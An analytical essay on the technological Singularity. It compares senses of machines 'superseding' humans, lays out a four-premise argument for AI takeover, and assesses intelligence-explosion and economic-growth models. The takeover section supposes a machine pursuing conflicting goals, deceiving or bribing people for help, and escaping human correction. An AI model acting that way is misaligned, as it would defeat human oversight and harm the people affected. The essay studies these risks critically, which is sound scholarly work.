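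In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing went further. He predicted that machines would outstrip our "feeble powers" and wrote that "at some stage therefore" we should expect them "to take control". His reasons are that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These advantages would help machines surpass us, but they don't explain why machines would want control or why turning off the power would no longer work.

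Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that people would never have to invent anything else afterwards, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso separates being surpassed from being displaced. It is also rather worrying, because it implies that people would not know how to control the machine until the machine told them. Barrat complains that writers often leave it out. Danaylov's list of definitions and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* both end the quotation just before the proviso.

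Good later stopped believing that people would stay in control. In 1998, he wrote in third-person biographical notes for an award that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He gave international competition as the reason we cannot prevent the machines from taking over. His change of mind therefore concerned whether countries can restrain themselves, and it did not depend on machines being more intelligent than he had supposed in 1965.

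Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own idea. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is incomplete, since rabbits didn't design us and had no say in what we would want. Vinge could imagine a more intelligent machine that obeyed, a "willing slave" with a thousand times our capabilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream, but rejected it because he thought any rules strict enough to keep a machine obedient would also make it less capable, so people competing with one another would prefer the dangerous version. Like Good in 1998, he thought human competition would lead from machines surpassing us to machines displacing us.

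In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He meant something much worse than machines becoming more intelligent than we are. That isn't clear from this remark alone, but the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reports him as saying that such an AI "could spell the end of the human race". The Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* quotes a similar remark to the *Financial Times*, about the risk that computers "develop intelligence and take over". His reason there was that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, whereas people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit from genetic engineering. If machines improve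 faster than people, we have reason to expect them to get ahead, but we can't infer from this what they would do next.

Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that he expected people to "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". He agreed that a machine might one day exceed our intelligence, but thought nobody could know whether it would then help us, ignore and sideline us, or destroy us. Greater intelligence alone does not determine which of these would happen.

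Some definitions of the Singularity include one of the other senses. The philosopher Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a sharp turn after which the development of AI is "out of human control and hard to predict". Sean Arnott, whom Danaylov quotes, describes our creations as "rendering us obsolete". Machines that were far more intelligent than people but entirely obedient would satisfy the intelligence-based definition but not Müller's.

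### Chaisson's alternative

Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, writes of human minds "ostensibly superseded and perhaps supplanted" by AI, which treats being superseded and being supplanted as different events. He doubts that the second has to follow the first. He thinks people might conceivably become more like machines while machines become more like people, with the two "neither merging nor dominating, as much as coexisting".

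Chaisson's evidence is energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. It rises from stars to plants, animals and societies, and he proposes it as a measure of complexity. An average modern citizen uses about 5 × 10⁵ ergs per second per gram, and a military jet about 10⁸, or 200 times as much. Chaisson concludes that some machines are already more complex than the people who built them, but he adds that this doesn't make them more intelligent. Aircraft score higher than computers on this measure, so it can't be used to judge whether machines have surpassed human intelligence.

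The case for coexistence rests on precedent. Plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit, and galaxies gave rise to stars without either dominating. But Chaisson also writes that most complex systems in the history of the universe have gone extinct, with "few winners and mostly losers". He thinks new forms of complexity will inevitably emerge, and that some might eventually supplant humanity, much as people "took precedence" over plants and reptiles.

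Coexistence also doesn't rule out domination. People and gorillas coexist, but people decide how much forest the gorillas have. Machines could likewise share the planet with us for thousands of years while making all the important decisions. Chaisson's forecast of coexistence is therefore a reply to Hawking on extinction. It is a reply on control only if it includes the claim of "neither dominating", and Chaisson's examples from astronomy and botany give that claim little support.

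### From greater ability to loss of control

The authors who expect superior machines to take over need more than superior intelligence. Put together from their various remarks, the argument has four premises:

1. Some machine will be far better than people at activities that bring influence, such as planning, persuasion and the design of technology.
2. That machine will pursue goals that conflict with ours.
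3. It will have the means to act on those goals.
4. People will not be able to correct or stop it in time.

If all four are true, people lose control. Each is open to objections.

**Greater ability.** Müller reports the criticism that Kurzweil and Bostrom assume a single scale of intelligence. The premise doesn't require such a scale, because it refers only to particular abilities. A machine that was very bad at jokes and music could still be dangerous if it was good enough at strategy.

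*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, raises a different objection, that many problems stay hard however capable the solver becomes. If each extra item in a scheduling problem doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. This is a good reason not to imagine a superintelligence as all-powerful. But to surpass humans, a machine only has to do better than they do, and chess programs beat us without playing perfectly. Walsh doubted that there would be runaway growth, but in 2016 he predicted that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years.

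**Conflicting goals.** A long tradition in ethics, which Müller traces to Kant, holds that more rational beings understand better what is right and are better able to do it. If so, a superintelligent machine would be superhumanly good. The usual reply is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that rationality and morality are independent, so a mind at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. This is plausible, because knowing how to do something seems different from wanting to do it, and clever people aren't reliably kind.

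Orthogonality establishes only that bad goals are possible, not that they are likely. The Singularity Institute offers a reason to think they are likely that doesn't involve malice. Humans need scarce resources to survive, and an AI might have other uses for them. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would not be hostile to us, but it might have a use for the land and electricity we depend on.

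Even if the machine's designers choose its goals and would not choose that one, they might ask for something that sounds desirable and discover its consequences too late. Müller compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. The least settled part of the argument is probably how often this would happen with a capable machine, which could presumably work out what its designers meant but would not necessarily pursue it.

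The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* recounts Bostrom's comparison of people with gorillas. Both are primates, but people dominate the planet while gorillas are close to extinction. The comparison suggests that a modest advantage in intelligence can bring overwhelming power.

Humans took a very long time to turn their greater intelligence into power, and they did so with hands, language and large numbers. A lone genius born among gorillas would not have ruled them. The most intelligent people don't usually run countries either. A program on a server starts with no army, no money and no legal rights.

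The best reply is that people would supply these things themselves. Vinge thought the "economic, military, even artistic" advantage of each step in automation was so compelling that banning the step would only ensure that someone else took it first. If companies let machines manage their money and generals let them fly aircraft, the machines have means without seizing them. Each job that people hand over therefore makes the third premise easier to believe, though the argument doesn't require replacement, because a machine might instead deceive or bribe people into helping it.

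Turing suggested stopping machines by turning off the power. That would probably work on a single machine in one building if its owners noticed the problem early. Müller points out that the difficulty of control depends largely on the speed of the "take-off" to superintelligence, and a slow one would give people years to notice and correct mistakes. Walsh expects that we will have to program much of any superhuman ability "painfully ourselves", in which case the effects on society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predict.

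There are two replies. First, a slow take-off also gives people time to become dependent on the machines, as in Kaczynski's account, so they may lose the option of turning them off before they want to use it. Second, competition may stop people from turning the machines off even when they can, because a country that does so falls behind one that does not. Competition is a strong reason for any single company or government to keep its machines on, but a much weaker one if all of them act together. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government feared it. His only evidence is the size of the advantage, and agreements to limit weapons, some of which have lasted for decades, suggest that he was too pessimistic.

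The argument is therefore incomplete rather than refuted. Its second and fourth premises depend on how people design the machines and whether they cooperate, which nobody can infer from a comparison of intelligence. Müller adds that the subject deserves discussion even if a singularity is very unlikely, because the stakes are so high and the sceptics could be wrong. This is a reason to study the risk, but it doesn't support the premises.

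### The sense that the definition needs

If the Singularity is defined only by intelligence, "supersede" has to mean "surpass". Whether machines replace people depends partly on wages, laws and customers' preferences, and whether they displace people also depends on goals and institutions. If the definition included either, factors other than intelligence could determine whether the Singularity had occurred. A government could postpone it by banning machines from certain jobs, or bring it forward by subsidising them, without changing what any machine could do.

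The ordinary meaning of "superseded" does count against this reading. It could be taken to mean that human intelligence is superseded only when people stop relying on it, just as the telegraph was superseded only when people stopped sending telegrams. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the Singularity an event in the history of employment. The cheap translation program would then count towards it, while a brilliant machine locked in a laboratory would not. The definition would have been clearer with "surpass".

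Replacement matters to workers worried about redundancy and to economists studying automation and growth. Hawking, and Good in his later years, feared displacement, which is also the hardest of the three to reverse. Machines that fall behind again no longer surpass us, and employers can rehire people they replaced, but people who have lost the power to overrule machines may be unable to regain it unless the machines allow it.

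## How fast the crossing could be, and whether an explosion would follow

The intelligence-based definition doesn't specify how fast machines surpass people or whether an intelligence explosion follows. Many writers expect an explosion, and Chalmers makes it part of the meaning of "singularity". He distinguishes a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He suggests that the core sense lies between them. It refers to an intelligence explosion produced by the process Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

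An intelligence explosion, in which machines drive their own improvement, needs different evidence from the crossing itself. A graph of machine scores rising past human scores doesn't show whether human engineers or the machines themselves produced the rise.

### Passing people at a steady pace

An example with invented numbers illustrates Sandberg's linear takeover. If human scores on an overall test of intelligence range from 90 to 110, and the best machine scores 10 + 2t after t years, it enters the human range in year 40 and leaves it in year 50, gaining the same 2 points every year. Crossing the range would take one year at a constant 20 points a year and a century at a constant 0.2.

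Sandberg explains the surprise this might cause by assuming that apparent intelligence rises exponentially with the score. If it doubles every 10 points, the machine seems 256 times as intelligent in year 40 as it did at the start, and 1,024 times in year 50. Three quarters of the apparent improvement comes in the last ten years, so people living through it could easily mistake it for an explosion.

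Progress can even slow down as machines pass people. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology blog at Princeton University, describes tasks such as image recognition, where researchers count mistakes. The human error rate stays the same, while the machine's falls exponentially and eventually matches it. Suppose people get 5% of the answers wrong, and the machine starts at 20% and halves its error rate every two years. It matches people after four years. Its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in the first two years, 5 in the next two, and only 2.5 in the two after that.

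### How long programs took to pass through the human range

Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. Their estimates are 49 years for chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), about 38 for English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), more than 30 for Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and about 21 for the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). They estimated only three years for recognising the objects in photographs (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

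| Task | Beginner level | Top human level, or close to it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The starting dates are uncertain. The chess date comes from a graph whose source AI Impacts could not find, and the StarCraft date comes from private conversations with programmers. Some of the finishing dates are also on the early side. The draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, but he was probably about 13th in that year's standings, and AlphaStar's advantage depends partly on how fast the rules let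 it issue commands.

The short time for photographs may be due more to a low human baseline than to the machines' ability. The researchers set the beginner level by trying the task themselves with a few friends, and the median score of the five was 81%. The top human level came from one trained annotator, who had an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after ten years of practice. If chess had so few serious players, a program would probably have overtaken the best of them much sooner.

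Bostrom predicted in 2002 that machines and humans would be roughly matched only briefly. These games are evidence against that for programs that people improved by hand, one game at a time. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which learn many tasks from one course of training. AI Impacts' 2020 estimates didn't cover those models.

Calling the crossing a "point" is therefore misleading unless the speaker specifies both a task and a baseline. The crossing dates for draughts and Go, for example, are 23 years apart. Even with a fixed task and baseline, the date can be uncertain. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess from 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851.

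### From Good's argument to three premises

Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds that if people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Because it can design something better than any of those, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

The fuller version of Chalmers's argument has three premises, again in the absence of defeaters:

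1. Equivalence: there will be AI, at or above the level of the average human.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which surpasses every human.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which surpasses every human by far.

The first two premises lead to a crossing, and only the third involves an explosion.

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This second argument is weaker if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers also acknowledges that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by the time he wrote.

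His case for extension depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because once it has produced a human-level system, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

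In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh objects to that claim about machine learning because being good at a task is different from being able to improve the way one learns it. Speech recognition had become much better by 2016, but the programs had done nothing to improve deep learning, the method behind them. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn, and IQ scores rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

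This objection only slightly weakens the extension premise, because human engineers can make the improvements, and Walsh himself credits them with the progress in deep learning. It matters much more for amplification, where the machines have to design their successors. A system could surpass every human at medicine, law and physics and still have no good ideas about how to build its successor. Such a system would meet many people's list of tasks for a crossing, but no explosion would follow.

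### The proportionality thesis

To support amplification, Chalmers reasons by mathematical induction, which proves something for every member of a sequence by showing that each case leads to the next. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Let δ be the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator, preferably expressed as a ratio. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
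2. If there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. If the sequence continues indefinitely, it eventually reaches AI++.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which Chalmers derives from the proportionality thesis, applied here to intelligence as a whole. Under this thesis, if AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, it can design something at least 10% more intelligent than anything its creator could have designed, including AI₁ itself.

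Good's original reasoning shows that each machine can design a better one, but not that the improvements would be large enough to produce an explosion. If intelligence and programming ability both grow by 10% each generation, both increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

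In an intermediate case, the gains are 10%, then half of 10%, then a third of 10%, and so on. Growth has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations. So even if machines could go on improving themselves forever, an explosion would not necessarily follow.

The proportionality thesis doesn't have to hold for ever, though. Chalmers needs it only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

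Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new state-of-the-art AI model takes about three months. At that pace, the 49 generations would take a little over 12 years. That is fast by historical standards, but long enough for governments to hold several elections.

The process would be much quicker if the machines also sped up. Suppose that each generation needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never reaches four years. But the last 39 of the 49 generations would have to fit into about a day and a half. Chalmers accepts that physics prevents such a process from continuing forever, but he thinks it could still take speed and intelligence far beyond human levels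 in a short time.

### An explosion that starts below the human level

Chalmers points out that a system with far less overall intelligence than people could start the sequence, provided that it could improve itself or design better successors. If such a system scored 20 where people score 100 and gained 10% a generation, it would overtake them in the 17th generation. The crossing would then be an ordinary step in an explosion already under way. He adds that it isn't obvious whether such a system is possible, because the clearest example of something able to create greater intelligence is a human being.

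Walsh also doubts that the human level is a special threshold, but he uses this as an argument against the singularity. He asks whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the most intelligent person ever before runaway growth began. Bostrom and others expect superhuman AI to follow human-level AI quickly, and one reason people give is that only humans are intelligent enough to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, that we are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the process. He is right that the threshold for an explosion, if there is one, need not be the human level. But it could be lower as well as higher, so this is hardly a reason to think an explosion less likely.

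A sudden change doesn't require self-improvement. AISafety.info defines a "hard takeoff" as a sudden transition to superintelligence, whatever causes it. Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of explosive self-improvement, now thinks that human engineers may reach superintelligence first, through large advances in ordinary engineering. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects it to begin gradually.

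### Are the returns diminishing?

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Walsh thinks the history of AI should lead us to expect them, since researchers have often made the easy advances first and then run into great difficulties. He also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote with Mark Greaves about a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to take the next step.

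Thorstad makes a similar argument from economics. By the 2010s, regularly doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, and that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. He considers sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence an unusual prediction that needs very strong evidence, which he thinks its advocates haven't provided.

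Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can make large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than the average person but helped design the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it is a single case, chosen because Turing succeeded. Many people about as gifted invented nothing comparable, and Turing could build on the work of earlier mathematicians.

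Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from human evolution instead. If each improvement in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It didn't take ten times as long. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". At most, it shows that improvements to brains had not met steeply diminishing returns by the time humans evolved. Hominids also weren't using their intelligence to design better hominids, so the example provides little evidence about the proportionality thesis.

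Showing that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the debate for either side. Transistor counts kept doubling because the number of researchers grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If AI systems can do research, every improvement in AI adds to the research effort, and whether an explosion follows depends on which grows faster, that effort or the difficulty.

### How strong the feedback has to be

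Yudkowsky illustrates the race with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Below 1, the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The speed of the reaction also depends on delays. A small fraction of the neutrons arrived late, and without them the pile would not have sustained itself. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

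He describes three possible futures in the same terms, though he doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, if the return on cognitive work is only its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work yield 6.91 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the yield to just 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and a single system improves itself very quickly without waiting for anyone to build new factories.

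Machines could surpass people in all three futures, even the fizzle. In that future, engineers build AI at the level of von Neumann, far above an average adult, but millions of copies achieve little more than one, and employing people costs less than running the AI.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate something like k from data. They asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power used for training. In their main model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research, which produces better algorithms. Economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The elasticities are multiplied together, so a low one at any link weakens the whole loop.

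Two of the three links have rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which works out to roughly 15% per point.

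The third link is how much each point increases research effort, and there is hardly any direct evidence about it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the experience of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, and reaching it would have required a gain of about tenfold.

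Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may also be growing much faster now, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows which quantities matter and gives some reason to think that the feedback wasn't yet self-sustaining, but it can't rule out that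 it was or soon will be.

### AI in AI research

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI is increasingly used in research, though much of this evidence comes from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a long program can be useless. A more relevant test compared Claude's decisions about what to do in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

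OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but the company was unlikely to pay for such an increase unless it expected a benefit. The benefits are uneven. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems that ask for a faster or more efficient program, but they often fail at complex debugging. A well-known 2025 study of experienced open-source programmers found that AI made them slower.

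Forecasts vary partly because they are about different things. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration if the system built its successor no faster than people would have.

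Automating most of the work may not speed it up much either. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost £50 million, and that AI makes one of them a million times cheaper. The total falls from £100 million to just over £50 million, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve limits it. They think spurts are most likely where it's easy to check whether a change has worked.

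### Software, chips and factories

Computing power could be the bottleneck. If new algorithms help only on larger computers, or researchers need ever larger experiments to find them, better software alone won't sustain an explosion. Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reply that AI could also improve the supply of computing power. They describe three feedback loops and estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated the work.

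| What AI automates | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Software and chip design | Many months to produce the new chips | About 75% | A further 10⁶ times |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | A further 10⁵ times on Earth |

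Each row of the table adds a loop to the ones above it, so the chance of an explosion rises down the table, but the delays grow too. An explosion that needed all three loops would probably be the least sudden, since robots would have to mine materials and build factories.

The 50% for software comes mainly from an estimate that doubling research effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. When the figure is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, so twice the effort could multiply efficiency by anything from 1.3 to 12. With so wide a range, the 50% mostly reflects uncertainty. It also doesn't conflict with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues, which concerns feedback in 2026, while people still did much of the research.

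All these chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people might choose not to build more intelligent machines or might stop others from building them. Small signs of resistance have already appeared. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

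It is even harder to estimate how far an explosion could go before it reached physical limits. Davidson and colleagues think software alone could produce four more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to get from human level to Chalmers's AI++.

An explosion might also happen without a crossing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a hospital is better managed. The resulting machine might be extraordinarily good at mathematics and at making its own code more efficient, but still worse than people at many other things. If the comparison covers nearly all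 cognitive tasks, such a machine would not have superseded human intelligence. It might do so later if it discovered a way to learn other tasks from very few examples.

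## How economic definitions differ

Economists who write about a singularity usually mean an economic singularity, which is a lasting, sharp acceleration of economic growth, in some models towards infinite output in finite time. A machine that could speed up its own code but not manage a hospital would not meet the intelligence-based definition, but it might still make an economy grow several times faster.

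The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes the singularity as a boundary that computing and artificial intelligence might cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He puts the boundary at growth of 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. The growth also has to last, so Guyana's growth of more than 60% in 2022, which came from new offshore oilfields, would not count.

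In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a particular date. They think Vinge's 1993 essay predicts Type II and Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, predicts Type I. However, Vinge's essay is about superhuman minds and doesn't forecast output.

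### The growth equation

A short equation shows how growth can explode:

X' = gX^φ

X is a quantity such as knowledge or output, X' is the amount it gains each year, and g is a constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly the existing stock of X helps produce more of it. All three cases in the table start at X = 1 with g = 0.02, so growth begins at 2% a year.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
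|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | Infinite |

When φ is 1, growth is exponential and stays at 2% a year. When φ is 0.5, X keeps rising but its growth rate falls. When φ is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever X doubles, and X follows the same kind of curve that von Foerster fitted to world population. The growth rate passes Nordhaus's 20% in year 45, five years before X becomes infinite. X eventually becomes infinite for any φ above 1, but with a φ of 1.1 this wouldn't happen until year 500.

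Sandberg complains that economists tend to choose equations that rule out explosive growth. He cites one paper that accepts only models in which knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and was never zero at any finite time in the past. The first condition excludes every φ above 1 and the second excludes every φ below 1, so only exponential growth is left. He thinks this is too strict, since a model can be useful even if it stops holding before the date when it predicts infinite knowledge.

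### Explosive growth without machines

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives the φ = 2 curve from a model that contains no machine intelligence. It has three assumptions:

1. Better technology raises income per person, but a larger population lowers it, because more people share the same land.
2. Population grows until income per person is back at a fixed subsistence level. Better technology therefore leads to more people and not to richer ones.
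3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population.

Output is Ap^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1. Under the second assumption, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Under the third, technology grows at the rate gp, where g is a constant. Population therefore grows at the rate gp/(1 − α), or 3gp if α is two thirds. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the number of people added per unit of time, p', is proportional to p².

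The historical record roughly fits this. Kremer's table lists a population of 125,000 a million years before Christ, growing by 0.0003% a year. In the year 1 there were 170 million people, growing by 0.06%, and in 1960 about 3 billion, growing by 2%. Growth rose with population, as the model predicts, although not in strict proportion. From the year 1 to 1960, population rose about 18-fold and its growth rate 36-fold. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in technology and population.

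The result doesn't depend much on the third assumption. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a more general equation for research because he thought it arbitrary to assume that each invention raises technology by a constant percentage. Kremer uses this equation in his model and tries an extreme case, in which each invention adds only a constant amount. Population growth is then proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p, which still leads to an infinite population on a finite date.

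The second assumption failed. As people became richer they had fewer children, and population growth fell to 1.8% a year in the 1980s. Kremer can reproduce this by letting fertility decline at high incomes, which breaks the link between better technology and more inventors. Sandberg points out that growth could become extremely rapid if people could copy "mental capital", as they could with AI or brain emulations. Copying would restore the link, because an economy could turn extra output directly into more researchers. The copies would have to be as good as human researchers, or nearly so, but not necessarily better.

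Output has followed a similar curve. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy writes that the world economy has, on average, grown faster as it has become larger, and that it doubled between 2000 and 2019 to $74 trillion. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* fits a hyperbolic curve to world output from the year 1 to 1973 and accounts for 99.86% of the variation. This fit is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the variation comes from the last few decades of the series, and the early numbers are largely guesses. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had modelled the data called them "so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to informal argument.

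### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can also be read as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the economist Robin Hanson's work the main attempt to explore this possibility. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits two models to estimates of world output over two million years. The simple model adds exponential curves, as if the old and new parts of the economy grew side by side without affecting each other. The model Hanson prefers lets those parts compete with or help one another.

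| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | None | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Both models miss the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. The hyperbola has far fewer parameters, so we would expect it to fit less well.

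In the preferred model, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next growth mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, Hanson calculates, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, the economy would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

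The evidence for a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is weak because it comes from just three earlier jumps in speed, one of them from the growth of animal brains to that of human hunting populations. The preferred model has also not done very well since Hanson published it. It implies growth of about 5% a year in the two decades before 2020, whereas an economy that doubles in 19 years grows at about 3.7%. When Hanson used the length of earlier modes to estimate when the next one would begin, the preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000.

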